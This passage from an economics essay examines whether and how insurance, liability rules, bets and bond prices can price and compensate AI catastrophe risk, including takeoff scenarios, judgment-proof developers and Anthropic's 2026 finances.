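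Insurers can also price imagined events. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the US Treasury has them do this for terrorism, and want the same for AI catastrophes. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and requires all but the smallest insurers in the market to estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. By one estimate, over 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a comparable exercise at the Lloyd's market in 2023. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

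The exercise would cost little and probably be worth doing, mainly because insurers would have to find out which of their policies a single AI failure could affect. It would supply L, the cost of a given scenario, and help with K, but it would not estimate how likely the scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriting would also play down the least plausible catastrophes and calm exaggerated fears. That is harder to believe if the Treasury supplies the scenario, because insurers could then price an absurd event carefully without having to judge whether it is plausible. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, in which case a scenario confined to one state would be a poor guide to its size.

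For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend using safety and performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. Suppose an AI agent makes a costly mistake in 2 of 10,000 test tasks. A firm that gives it a million tasks a year can expect about 200 such mistakes, and at $500 each the expected loss is $100,000. The insurer can repeat the test on each new version of the agent instead of waiting a year or more for claims. This only works if the test tasks resemble the firm's real ones, which an insurer could check against early claims.

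Estimating failure rates from tests does not work for catastrophes, because showing that the rate is low enough takes too many tests. If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A firm that runs 10 million tasks a year and wants less than a 1% annual chance of disaster needs a failure rate below one in a billion, which would take about 3 billion tests without a failure to show. Tests can also miss hazards that nobody thought to include. A test that finds a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, may still give useful warning, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from that finding takes judgment.

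### Pricing a laboratory pandemic

Research on dangerous pathogens is a good test of these methods because people have tried hard to estimate its risks. In experiments published in 2012, scientists altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help prevent a pandemic by improving surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident would start one.

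Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed pricing the risk of research and adding that price to the cost of each grant. They argue that funders already know how to compare uncertain scientific benefits with costs, and that only the cost to the public is missing from their budgets. The price could come from compulsory liability insurance or a government-commissioned risk assessment.

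Several groups had already estimated the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of laboratory accidents in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), which they corrected in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015). They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one high-security laboratory works on a virulent, transmissible flu virus, and the death toll at 20 million to 1.6 billion. That is an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year. At $1 million per life, an invented and rather low value, the surcharge would be $2 billion to $1.6 trillion a year, and even $2 billion would end the research.

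A study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the US government commissioned, was less alarming. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites its estimate of a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in the United States causes a global pandemic, and a toll of 4 million to 80 million deaths from outbreaks of natural flu strains. Multiplying these at the same $1 million per life gives $80 million to $80 billion a year for the whole American field. If the lower figure is right, a funder could pay a promising project's share of it. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the disputed experiments, thought the risk was far smaller. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, compares his estimate of about one event in 33 billion years with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which is more than three million times higher.

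No insurance market exists for this risk. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the worst losses would bankrupt any reinsurer, and that building a model could cost more than an insurer would ever earn because there are so few laboratories to insure. They suggest that governments cap the liability and perhaps subsidise the modelling.

A cap makes the risk insurable, but the premium then does little to encourage safety. If a policy has a $1 billion cap, full collateral and an r of 6%, the capital costs $60 million a year. The expected loss is $100,000 at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of probabilities and $1 million at the top, so the premium is between $60.1 million and $61 million. A laboratory that cut its accident risk by 90% would save at most about 1.5%, and using Fouchier's figure would hardly change the premium. An insurer that spread the risk widely and held less capital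 would reward safety more, but the cap would still leave nearly all the harm of a real pandemic out of the price.

A government could instead charge each laboratory for the whole expected harm and hold no capital in advance, since it could draw on taxpayers if a loss occurred. On these numbers that option looks better, at least for the largest losses. It would also cover harm for which no court would hold a laboratory liable. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007, nobody could prove that a specific party had been negligent, and farmers and taxpayers paid. But official assessors would have no profit at stake in getting the number right, and the laboratories and their critics would both lobby them over which of the widely differing serious estimates to use.

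### How well insurers have priced new catastrophes

In an appendix to his article, Trout reviews the industry's record and concludes that insurers are competent at pricing known unknowns, which are risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, but fail ruinously at pricing unknown unknowns, which they haven't thought of. His main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. If the ratio is above 90%, they have probably charged too little, and if it is below 40%, perhaps too much.

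Cyber insurance is his best example of success. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% paid out more than they took in between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, hasn't led to large price rises.

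This record is good evidence that insurers can run a profitable cyber business, but much weaker evidence that they can price a cyber catastrophe. Some NotPetya losses never appeared in the cyber figures. The drug company Merck, for example, fought for years over a $1.4 billion claim from the attack under its property policies. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low sub-limits for catastrophic scenarios explain part of the profits. The worst loss may also be yet to come. One estimate he cites puts a one-in-250-year cyber loss for American insurers at $30 billion, ten times NotPetya. A ten-year record has only about a 4% chance of including such a year, so healthy results are little evidence that insurers can price one.

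Cyber loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to COVID-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems and gave criminals new ways to exploit frightened people, and he counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic's side effects. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, which supports his explanation. But cyber insurers took a correlated loss that they hadn't priced, and classifying it as a pandemic loss makes their record look better than it was.

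Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well. They had modelled pandemics for years, and European rules required them to hold capital against one. But insurers that covered businesses against interruption lost heavily in the lockdowns. Many of them believed that their policies excluded pandemics, and courts ruled against them. This complicates Trout's distinction, because an insurer that excludes pandemics has thought of them. These insurers failed to foresee long lockdowns, as Trout says, but they also drafted their policies badly.

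Terrorism doesn't fit the distinction any better. Trout treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as something insurers wholly failed to foresee. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* notes that al Qaeda had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that the Oklahoma City bombing followed in 1995. Insurers knew that terrorism happened but hadn't worked out what it could cost them, and they neither charged for it nor excluded it. If "unknown" covers cases like this, it comes close to meaning "unpriced", and the claim that insurers price unknown risks badly is true by definition.

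A 1981 study of nuclear insurance premiums found that insurers were assuming far more frequent accidents than the leading official model, and later experience favoured the insurers. The comparison calls for some caution, because a probability worked out from premiums is too high if the analyst leaves in any of the insurers' cost of capital.

A narrower version of Trout's claim holds up better. Insurers do reasonably well with a danger when they have modelled it for the type of policy in question and policy limits cap their losses, but badly when it reaches them through policies written for other risks. Insurers have heard of an AI takeoff, so it counts as a known unknown, but like COVID-19 it could reach them through policies that weren't written for it, such as cyber, property and business-interruption cover.

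### Turning takeoff forecasts into a premium

An insurer pricing a takeoff would have to start from expert opinion, which varies widely in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite research returns that could allow runaway acceleration once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues find today's feedback too weak to sustain itself. The findings are compatible, but they could lead readers to very different odds of a takeoff in the next twelve months.

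Even firm odds of a takeoff would not be a p. A liability insurer also needs the chance that the takeoff causes the kind of harm the policy covers, and the chance that its customer is legally responsible. Suppose three experts give these answers for a single year:

| | Takeoff begins | It causes covered harm | Customer is liable | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
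| Moderate | 5% | 30% | 30% | 0.45% |
| Pessimist | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The sceptic's and the pessimist's probabilities of takeoff differ by a factor of 20, but their probabilities of a claim differ by a factor of 500 because they also disagree about each later step. For a $2 billion policy with full collateral and an r of 6%, their premiums are about $120 million and $220 million. If the insurer held only $200 million of capital, the premiums would be about $12 million and $112 million. Full collateral therefore makes the two premiums proportionally much closer, which may make a deal easier to reach, but it also means new evidence about takeoff would barely change the price.

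The insurer then has to combine the three answers. Their ordinary average is 1.8%, while their geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer when estimates differ by many multiples, is 0.28%. An insurer that gives each expert an equal chance of being right should use the ordinary average, because it determines the expected payout. But the pessimist's answer accounts for more than 90% of that average. Without the pessimist, the average would fall to 0.23%, so the choice of experts could affect the expected loss more than anything the experts had learned about AI.

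An insurer can learn over time which hurricane experts to trust by comparing their forecasts with what happened. It has little chance to do this with takeoff forecasts, because almost all of them are compatible with a decade without a takeoff, and if one does happen, there may be no insurance market left in which to use the lesson. Insurers can partly address this by asking for forecasts of smaller steps along the way, or by using scoring methods like the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards honest answers to questions nobody can check, although honest experts can still be wrong by a factor of 500.

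## Whether a policy on an AI takeoff could pay out

A correctly priced policy is still worthless if nobody can collect on it. For a payout to do any good:

1. The payer has to survive the event with enough money to keep its promises.
2. The buyer, an heir or an injured third party has to be alive to receive the money.
3. Courts have to work well enough to make a reluctant payer pay.
4. Both sides have to be able to verify that the event happened.
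5. Money has to buy something that the recipient wants.

Hurricane insurance easily meets these conditions. The insurer keeps most of its assets outside the hurricane's path, the courts reopen within weeks, and a cheque buys timber and labour. Whether takeoff insurance would meet the conditions depends on the takeoff, and four cases cover most of the range. The first is human extinction. In the second, a destructive takeoff, AI-run attacks might wreck banks and power grids for months, but society recovers. In the third, shared abundance, output soars and nearly everyone gets a good share of it. In the fourth, a wage collapse, output soars just as much, but the gains go to people who own capital, and most other people lose their pay.

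| Takeoff | Payer survives | Buyer survives | Courts work | Event is verifiable | Money is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Destruction | Some do | Usually | Perhaps slowly | Yes, but the cause may be disputed | Yes, if the currency survives |
| Shared abundance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Wage collapse | Yes, and probably richer | Yes | Only if the owners of AI still obey them | Yes, from employment statistics | Very |

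### What a promised dollar is worth

A promised dollar is worth p × q × m to the buyer, where p is the chance that the event happens, q is the chance that the buyer gets paid if it does, and m is how much a dollar would then be worth to the buyer compared with a dollar now.

The value of m depends on how rich the buyer would be. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the dismal theorem, that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable whenever a person's living standard halves. A buyer whose living standard falls to a quarter then has an m of 16, and one who becomes ten times as rich has an m of 0.01. Suppose also that each takeoff has a 1% chance of happening and that sellers charge $1.50 for each $100 they promise. (All of these numbers are invented.)

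| Takeoff | Buyer's living standard | q | m | Value now of a promised $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Destruction | Halves | 50% | 4 | $2.00 |
| Shared abundance | Rises tenfold | 90% | 0.01 | Less than 1 cent |
| Wage collapse | Falls by three-quarters | 60% | 16 | $9.60 |

Demand for extinction cover is zero, however likely buyers think extinction is. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely has no more reason to buy than someone who thinks it impossible, so a lack of buyers is no evidence that people feel safe. There is also almost no demand for cover against a takeoff that brings shared abundance, because buyers would pay now, while fairly poor, and receive the money when they hardly need it.

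Wage-collapse cover is worth more than six times its price, and it would be worth buying even if the buyer had only a 10% chance of getting paid. The value of 16 applies only to the first few dollars of a payout, because each further dollar goes to someone a little less poor. But a worker could buy a lot of cover before the value fell below $1.50.

Cover against destruction is less clearly worth buying than the table suggests, because the worst disasters make money more valuable and also bankrupt more insurers. Suppose that half of destructive takeoffs are mild, with an m of 2 and a 90% chance of payment, and half are severe, with an m of 6 and a 10% chance of payment. The average m is still 4 and the average chance of payment is still 50%, but the promise of $100 is now worth only $1.20, less than the cover costs.

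Sellers also care about what a dollar would be worth to them. In a wage collapse, an investor whose living standard doubles has an m of 0.25. Promising $100 therefore costs that investor the equivalent of 15 cents today, leaving aside the cost of tying up capital, and any price between 15 cents and $9.60 makes both sides better off. In a destructive takeoff that hurts the seller as badly as the buyer, the promise costs the seller as much as it's worth to the buyer, so they have no reason to trade. Wage collapse is the best of the four cases for insurance because it enriches some people who can then easily cover the losses of others.

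### Insuring wages

Hanson's plan in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* takes advantage of this difference by splitting index-fund shares into two claims, one that pays if mass job loss happens by a set date and one that pays if it doesn't. It also avoids relying on an insurer that might become insolvent, because the shares already exist when a worker buys a claim on them. Somebody only has to hold them safely and deliver them to whoever owns the claim that pays. Workers could build up their claims gradually, swap them for claims with later deadlines as the old ones approached, and sell some early if mass job loss began to look likely. Hanson prefers global funds, since a local economy might collapse along with local wages.

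He estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That buys only one year's pay, for a loss that may be permanent. At a 4% return, replacing the wage indefinitely takes $750,000, and insuring that amount at the same rate costs $7,500 a year, a quarter of the worker's pay. But if shares rise fivefold in a takeoff, the worker needs claims on only $150,000 of today's shares, which cost about $1,500 a year. That is a lot for someone earning $30,000, but it's possible, and even partial cover would help.

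Hanson's trigger, a fall in labour-force participation to below 10%, is also an imperfect measure of whether workers need the money. Participation could fall that far because people had become rich enough to stop working, and the claims would then pay workers who hardly needed it. Participation could also stay above 10% while wages fell to almost nothing, and the claims would then pay nothing to people who badly needed the money. A trigger based on typical earnings as well as participation would track need better, though it would give the two sides more to dispute.

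The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could change society in ways that would hurt even insured workers. Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. This seems right, but it depends on wide take-up, and Hanson says he hasn't yet persuaded anyone to pursue the plan, even among people who say they're very worried about AI. He also thinks current regulations may forbid selling such claims to workers.

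Shares in AI companies are a cruder hedge that workers can already buy. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a household that fears a sudden jump in AI productivity. The jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI stocks more than triple, while those on other stocks rise by 20%. If the jump has a 1% chance each year, AI stocks in the model sell for 26.5 times annual dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times, partly because AI stocks pay most when the household is poor.

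The model also includes extinction. If one jump in five kills everyone, the prices fall to 20.5 and 12.0 times dividends, because a hedge is worth less when its owner may not be alive to use it. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and had AI agents generate the rest. He warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The pricing results don't depend on it. Real AI stocks may be expensive for simpler reasons, such as fast-growing earnings.

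In the model, AI stocks are only a partial hedge because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable equity privately. Public share sales by AI developers would make the hedge more complete, but investors still couldn't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. Workers who own few shares would have little protection either way.

Government transfers could also protect households, without anyone buying anything in advance. In Chen's most extreme case, output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners' consumption would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even with 27% of the proceeds wasted. The tax raises so much because the owners have become so rich. But it depends on a government that can still tax them, and a private contract has the same weakness in a wage collapse.

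### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody can collect a payout after human extinction, but two people who disagree about its likelihood can still bet on it if the one who thinks it less likely pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

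The bet reverses the usual order of insurance by giving the pessimist, Yudkowsky, extra money to spend before any catastrophe. He has to repay it only if the world survives, when there are courts, currencies and people to collect the debt. If he dies first, the debt passes to his main heir, provided that person inherits more than $200 from him. The bet does not compensate anyone for extinction.

The bet is also an ordinary loan in most respects. Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan describes the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates will stay below that. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a lower rate, he should do that instead, because the bank won't collect after extinction either. Accepting the bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who discounts future money by 2% a year would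 need to put the chance of extinction above about 35% to gain from the bet, but someone who discounts it by 5.5% would break even if extinction were impossible.

Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. With less than four years to run, Colburn is in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more above inflation. This bet is stronger evidence of pessimism than the first, since someone who discounts by 2% a year would need to think extinction about 46% likely to accept these terms. But the stakes are still small, and both pessimists may value the publicity.

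Caplan asks why people who expect doom don't borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. One answer is that lenders limit loans to what a borrower can repay or pledge as security. A pessimist who gives extinction a 30% chance also expects a 70% chance of having to live with the debt. In a bet between a pessimist and an optimist who lends the money, a larger stake would make the optimist worry about repayment. But if the pessimist has to set aside enough to repay, they have no extra money to spend.

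Even a bet that covers extreme change in either direction may be worth little to the winner. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. If the economy booms, Karnofsky will probably have little use for $5,000, and if it collapses, he may have trouble collecting it.

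### What interest rates reveal

Bond prices might show what investors expect without anyone having to design a new contract. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a coming takeoff should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In the simplest version:

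real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not survive to see it. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% annual chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to either rate. In survey data from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth.

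Actual rates have been far below these levels. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 post, they pointed out that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at -2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

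Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect a prompt takeoff that makes everyone richer. But rates could stay low even if investors did expect one, as Decker (2025) explains in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* If AI brings new and better things to buy, a future dollar might be worth more than a dollar today, and people would save more.

Low rates are much weaker evidence about extinction, because fear of other disasters can offset the effect of extinction fears on rates. A safe bond pays in every future with survivors, so its price depends on the average m across all possible futures, with extinction counting as zero. Suppose investors see a 3% chance of extinction next year, a 1% chance that their living standard halves, and a 96% chance that nothing changes. The average m is (0.03 × 0) + (0.01 × 4) + (0.96 × 1) = 1, so interest rates would be the same as if investors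 were certain that nothing would change.

High rates would be ambiguous too. Under the formula above, a real rate of 7% could mean that investors expect growth of 6% a year, or growth of 1% and a 5% annual chance of extinction. Share prices are even harder to interpret, according to Chow and colleagues, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

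Traders who foresee extinction also have little reason to correct a mispriced market. A trader can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. Someone who correctly predicts a one-week takeoff may never profit. Borrowing to spend more today would be a more reliable way to benefit, but one household's spending has almost no effect on a country's interest rates.

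Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields changed, rather than their level, around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. By Chow and colleagues' argument, news of faster progress should have raised yields.

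One reassuring reading of the fall in yields, based on a simple model, is that an average release reduced investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or an end to scarcity by about 0.1 percentage points. But the fall could equally mean that they expected consumption to grow about 0.05 points a year more slowly. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and a co-author offer a third explanation, that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending and so makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, complicates all three explanations. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of it, yields fell around releases of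 closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

Comparing two bonds can separate some of these explanations, but it can't measure the chance of extinction. Suppose that, if extinction were impossible, two bonds maturing in 2050 would cost $50 and $60. A 20% chance of extinction before then would cut their prices to $40 and $48 but leave the ratio at five to six. The chance of extinction doesn't affect any such ratio, because no asset is worth anything afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi used this fact to test whether changing fears of extinction, or hopes of unlimited abundance, could alone explain their results. The ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bond prices moved at long maturities, so something else must have changed too, although the evidence was only marginally significant at some of them.

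The chance of extinction therefore affects the level of asset prices, but so do growth, inequality, government finances and fear of lesser disasters. Investors could come to believe in a 3% annual chance of extinction without any price clearly reflecting it.

### Charges paid beforehand

Compensation fails for extinction because it comes afterwards. A charge paid beforehand can still change what a developer does, because the money has value when it's paid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer must pay $1 billion a year for each percentage point of extinction risk that an assessor finds in its plans. At a risk of 0.5%, it pays $500 million. A safety programme that costs $100 million and cuts the risk to 0.3% would reduce the charge by $200 million, so the developer has a reason to adopt it even though nobody will ever collect a claim.

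Private insurers would not levy this charge on their own. In the premium formula pL + rK + costs, L is what the insurer would pay, and after extinction it would pay nothing. An insurer covering every kind of AI disaster could therefore ignore extinction when setting its price, and a competitor would undercut it if it charged for that risk. It would also have no financial reason to offer a discount for a safety measure that halved the chance of extinction but left the chance of smaller accidents unchanged.

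The charge has to come from somewhere else, such as a state fee on risk or heavier penalties for smaller harms with the same causes. Setting a fee requires a disputed estimate of the risk, while a penalty can be imposed after an actual harm. Both can work even if the money never reaches the people they're meant to protect, because the incentive comes from having to pay.

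## Developers whose possible harms exceed their assets

The law makes companies pay for the harm they cause partly so that they will take care, but a company can't lose more than it has. An injurer is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Even a company with $20 billion is judgment-proof if it could cause $500 billion of harm. Liability therefore starts to give a company less reason to take care once the possible harm exceeds its assets, which happens at levels of harm far below extinction.

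### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The standard model comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. A company that must pay for any harm it causes chooses the level of care that minimises:

cost of care + p × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

A developer can reduce the chance of an accident by taking care. If its assets exceed the possible harm, it weighs the whole harm against the cost of care, as society would want. If the harm exceeds its assets, it weighs only the assets it could lose against that cost.

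Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $0.5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion a year, five times what it costs. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.1 billion a year, and it doesn't take the precaution.

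The developer does even less to limit the size of a disaster. If a different precaution left the chance at 1% but halved the harm to $250 billion, society would again gain $2.5 billion a year, but the developer would gain nothing because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to limit further harm.

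Limited assets can also lead a company to run a project that does more harm than good. If the project earns $3 billion a year and carries the original 1% risk, its expected harm is $5 billion a year, so society would be better off without it. But the developer expects to lose only $0.2 billion a year to accidents, so it still expects to make $2.8 billion.

### What compulsory insurance changes

Compulsory insurance can help because it makes the developer pay for a possible disaster in advance, while it still has money. Trout describes premiums as drawing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. The developer still has only $20 billion to lose in a disaster, but it now pays a premium every year, and the premium falls if the developer becomes safer.

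This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium to match. Even with perfect pricing, the amount of cover has to be very large:

| Cover required | Total at stake, including the developer's $20 billion | Annual saving from the precaution | Worth $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
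| $80 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Break-even |
| $480 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

The developer breaks even only when $100 billion is at stake, five times the $20 billion that Trout considers the most cover any company has assembled by combining policies. A smaller requirement could still lead the developer to take cheaper precautions. With $20 billion of cover, for instance, it would adopt a version of the precaution that cost $0.15 billion, which it would otherwise refuse.

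A judgment-proof developer has no financial reason to buy this cover voluntarily. Cover of $80 billion would cost it $0.8 billion a year for the expected losses alone, and in a disaster the whole payout would go to victims it could not otherwise have paid. Its owners would lose everything with or without the policy. The developer might still insure against smaller lawsuits it could survive, and Trout notes that business customers practically require developers to carry some ordinary liability and cyber cover. But he expects those policies to exclude many of the worst losses, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

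The insurer may also be judgment-proof. Suppose an insurer with only $10 billion of assets sells the $80 billion policy. It can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $0.1 billion a year, and it can profitably charge far less than an insurer that could pay in full. The developer will prefer the cheaper policy, since it is buying insurance mainly to satisfy the law. The precaution would save this insurer only $0.05 billion a year, so even if the insurer passed on the entire saving, the developer would still not take the precaution.

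Capital rules should prevent this, but a disaster with a one-in-500 chance can fall outside the usual one-in-200-year test. Requiring full collateral would close that gap and help compensate victims, but it would be expensive. At the extra 6% return that investors wanted in the earlier pricing example, $80 billion of collateral would cost $4.8 billion a year, nearly ten times as much as the precaution it would bring about.

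### Spending money that victims would otherwise get

Limited assets can also make safety measures slightly cheaper for a developer, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. If a disaster bankrupts the developer, its remaining assets go to victims and other creditors. Money it had already spent on safety would otherwise have gone to them too, so they in effect bear part of the cost.

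This makes little difference when disasters are rare, as Trout concludes, following Shavell. In the main example, the developer spends $0.5 billion on the precaution and still faces a 0.5% chance of disaster. The creditors' expected share of the cost is therefore $2.5 million, so adopting the precaution leaves the developer with a net loss of $397.5 million instead of $400 million. If the remaining chance were 40%, the creditors' share would be $200 million, and the company might even spend too much on safety. The effect also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that limit its size.

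### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before doing dangerous work. In the main example, a developer with $100 billion in assets would break even on the precaution without any insurance. Nobody would have to inspect the developer or calculate a premium, because it would be risking its own money. But the rule would also exclude safe companies that could afford a premium but not a $100 billion reserve.

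Economic theory does not clearly favour either approach. Trout cites work suggesting that asset requirements may be better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, suggest that lawmakers might let developers choose between buying insurance and showing in some other way that they can pay. (Three of the seven authors work for a Japanese insurer or its research laboratory, and their report describes large AI risks as a possible growth market.)

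Asset requirements also depend on what counts as an asset. Cash in a trust would remain after an accident, but an AI company's other assets might not be worth much. Trout points out that AI start-ups' assets are mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or the skills of their staff. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so many of them could leave within weeks of a disaster.

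### Evidence from hazardous industries

Trout considers the evidence for the judgment-proof problem strong in environmental law, and cites two studies. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared industries by how much they exposed workers to dangers that cause illness years later, and found that small companies had multiplied in the more hazardous ones. We'd expect this if large companies were moving dangerous work into small ones that had little to lose, but other differences between the industries could also explain it.

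In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) provides more direct evidence by studying what happened when Texas began to enforce broader insurance requirements on oil and gas producers. The requirements made it harder for producers to escape the cost of environmental damage through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, while most large producers were unaffected. The fall in output suggests that some drilling had been profitable only because other people would pay for the damage.

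Both studies concern harms small enough for an ordinary company to insure against. The Texas results give some reason to expect that a similar rule would improve the behaviour of small AI developers, but less reason to expect this of large ones. Ringleb and Wiggins' findings suggest that a rich developer could get around any rule based on wealth by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts usually don't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

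### Whether AI developers are judgment-proof

People who misuse AI may be even less able to pay damages than the companies that build it. Weil and colleagues give the example of terrorists who use an AI system to help make a weapon. Victims could sue them but would probably recover little. This is one reason to make developers liable for some misuse, and it means a developer's finances can matter even when someone else intended the harm.

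Trout tested whether developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, an amount he thought insurers might be able to cover. Using 2025 figures, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta almost certainly could. He thought small start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was uncertain about Anthropic and OpenAI, because they would probably have needed new money from investors, whom the accident might have deterred. He was more confident that xAI could survive, because it had expensive computing equipment and Elon Musk's backing.

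Anthropic now passes easily. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its share sale in November was due to bring in another $79.4 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), and a private sale of shares to technology companies added $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, before subtracting any spending since September.

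Anthropic's reported losses make it look poorer than it is. It reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and its accounts recorded the increase as a loss even though no cash had left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that cash flow was positive in the first half of the year and considers the notes effectively converted already. If so, their holders would not compete with accident victims as creditors.

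If Anthropic went bankrupt after a catastrophe, its suppliers might compete with victims for its assets. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. These commitments aren't ordinary debts, because Anthropic has yet to receive most of what it will pay for, and suppliers could sell some of the computing power to others. But in a bankruptcy they could claim for what they lost. If victims were owed $500 billion, suppliers claimed $300 billion, and the two groups shared $237 billion in proportion to their claims, victims would get about $148 billion, or 30 cents on the dollar.

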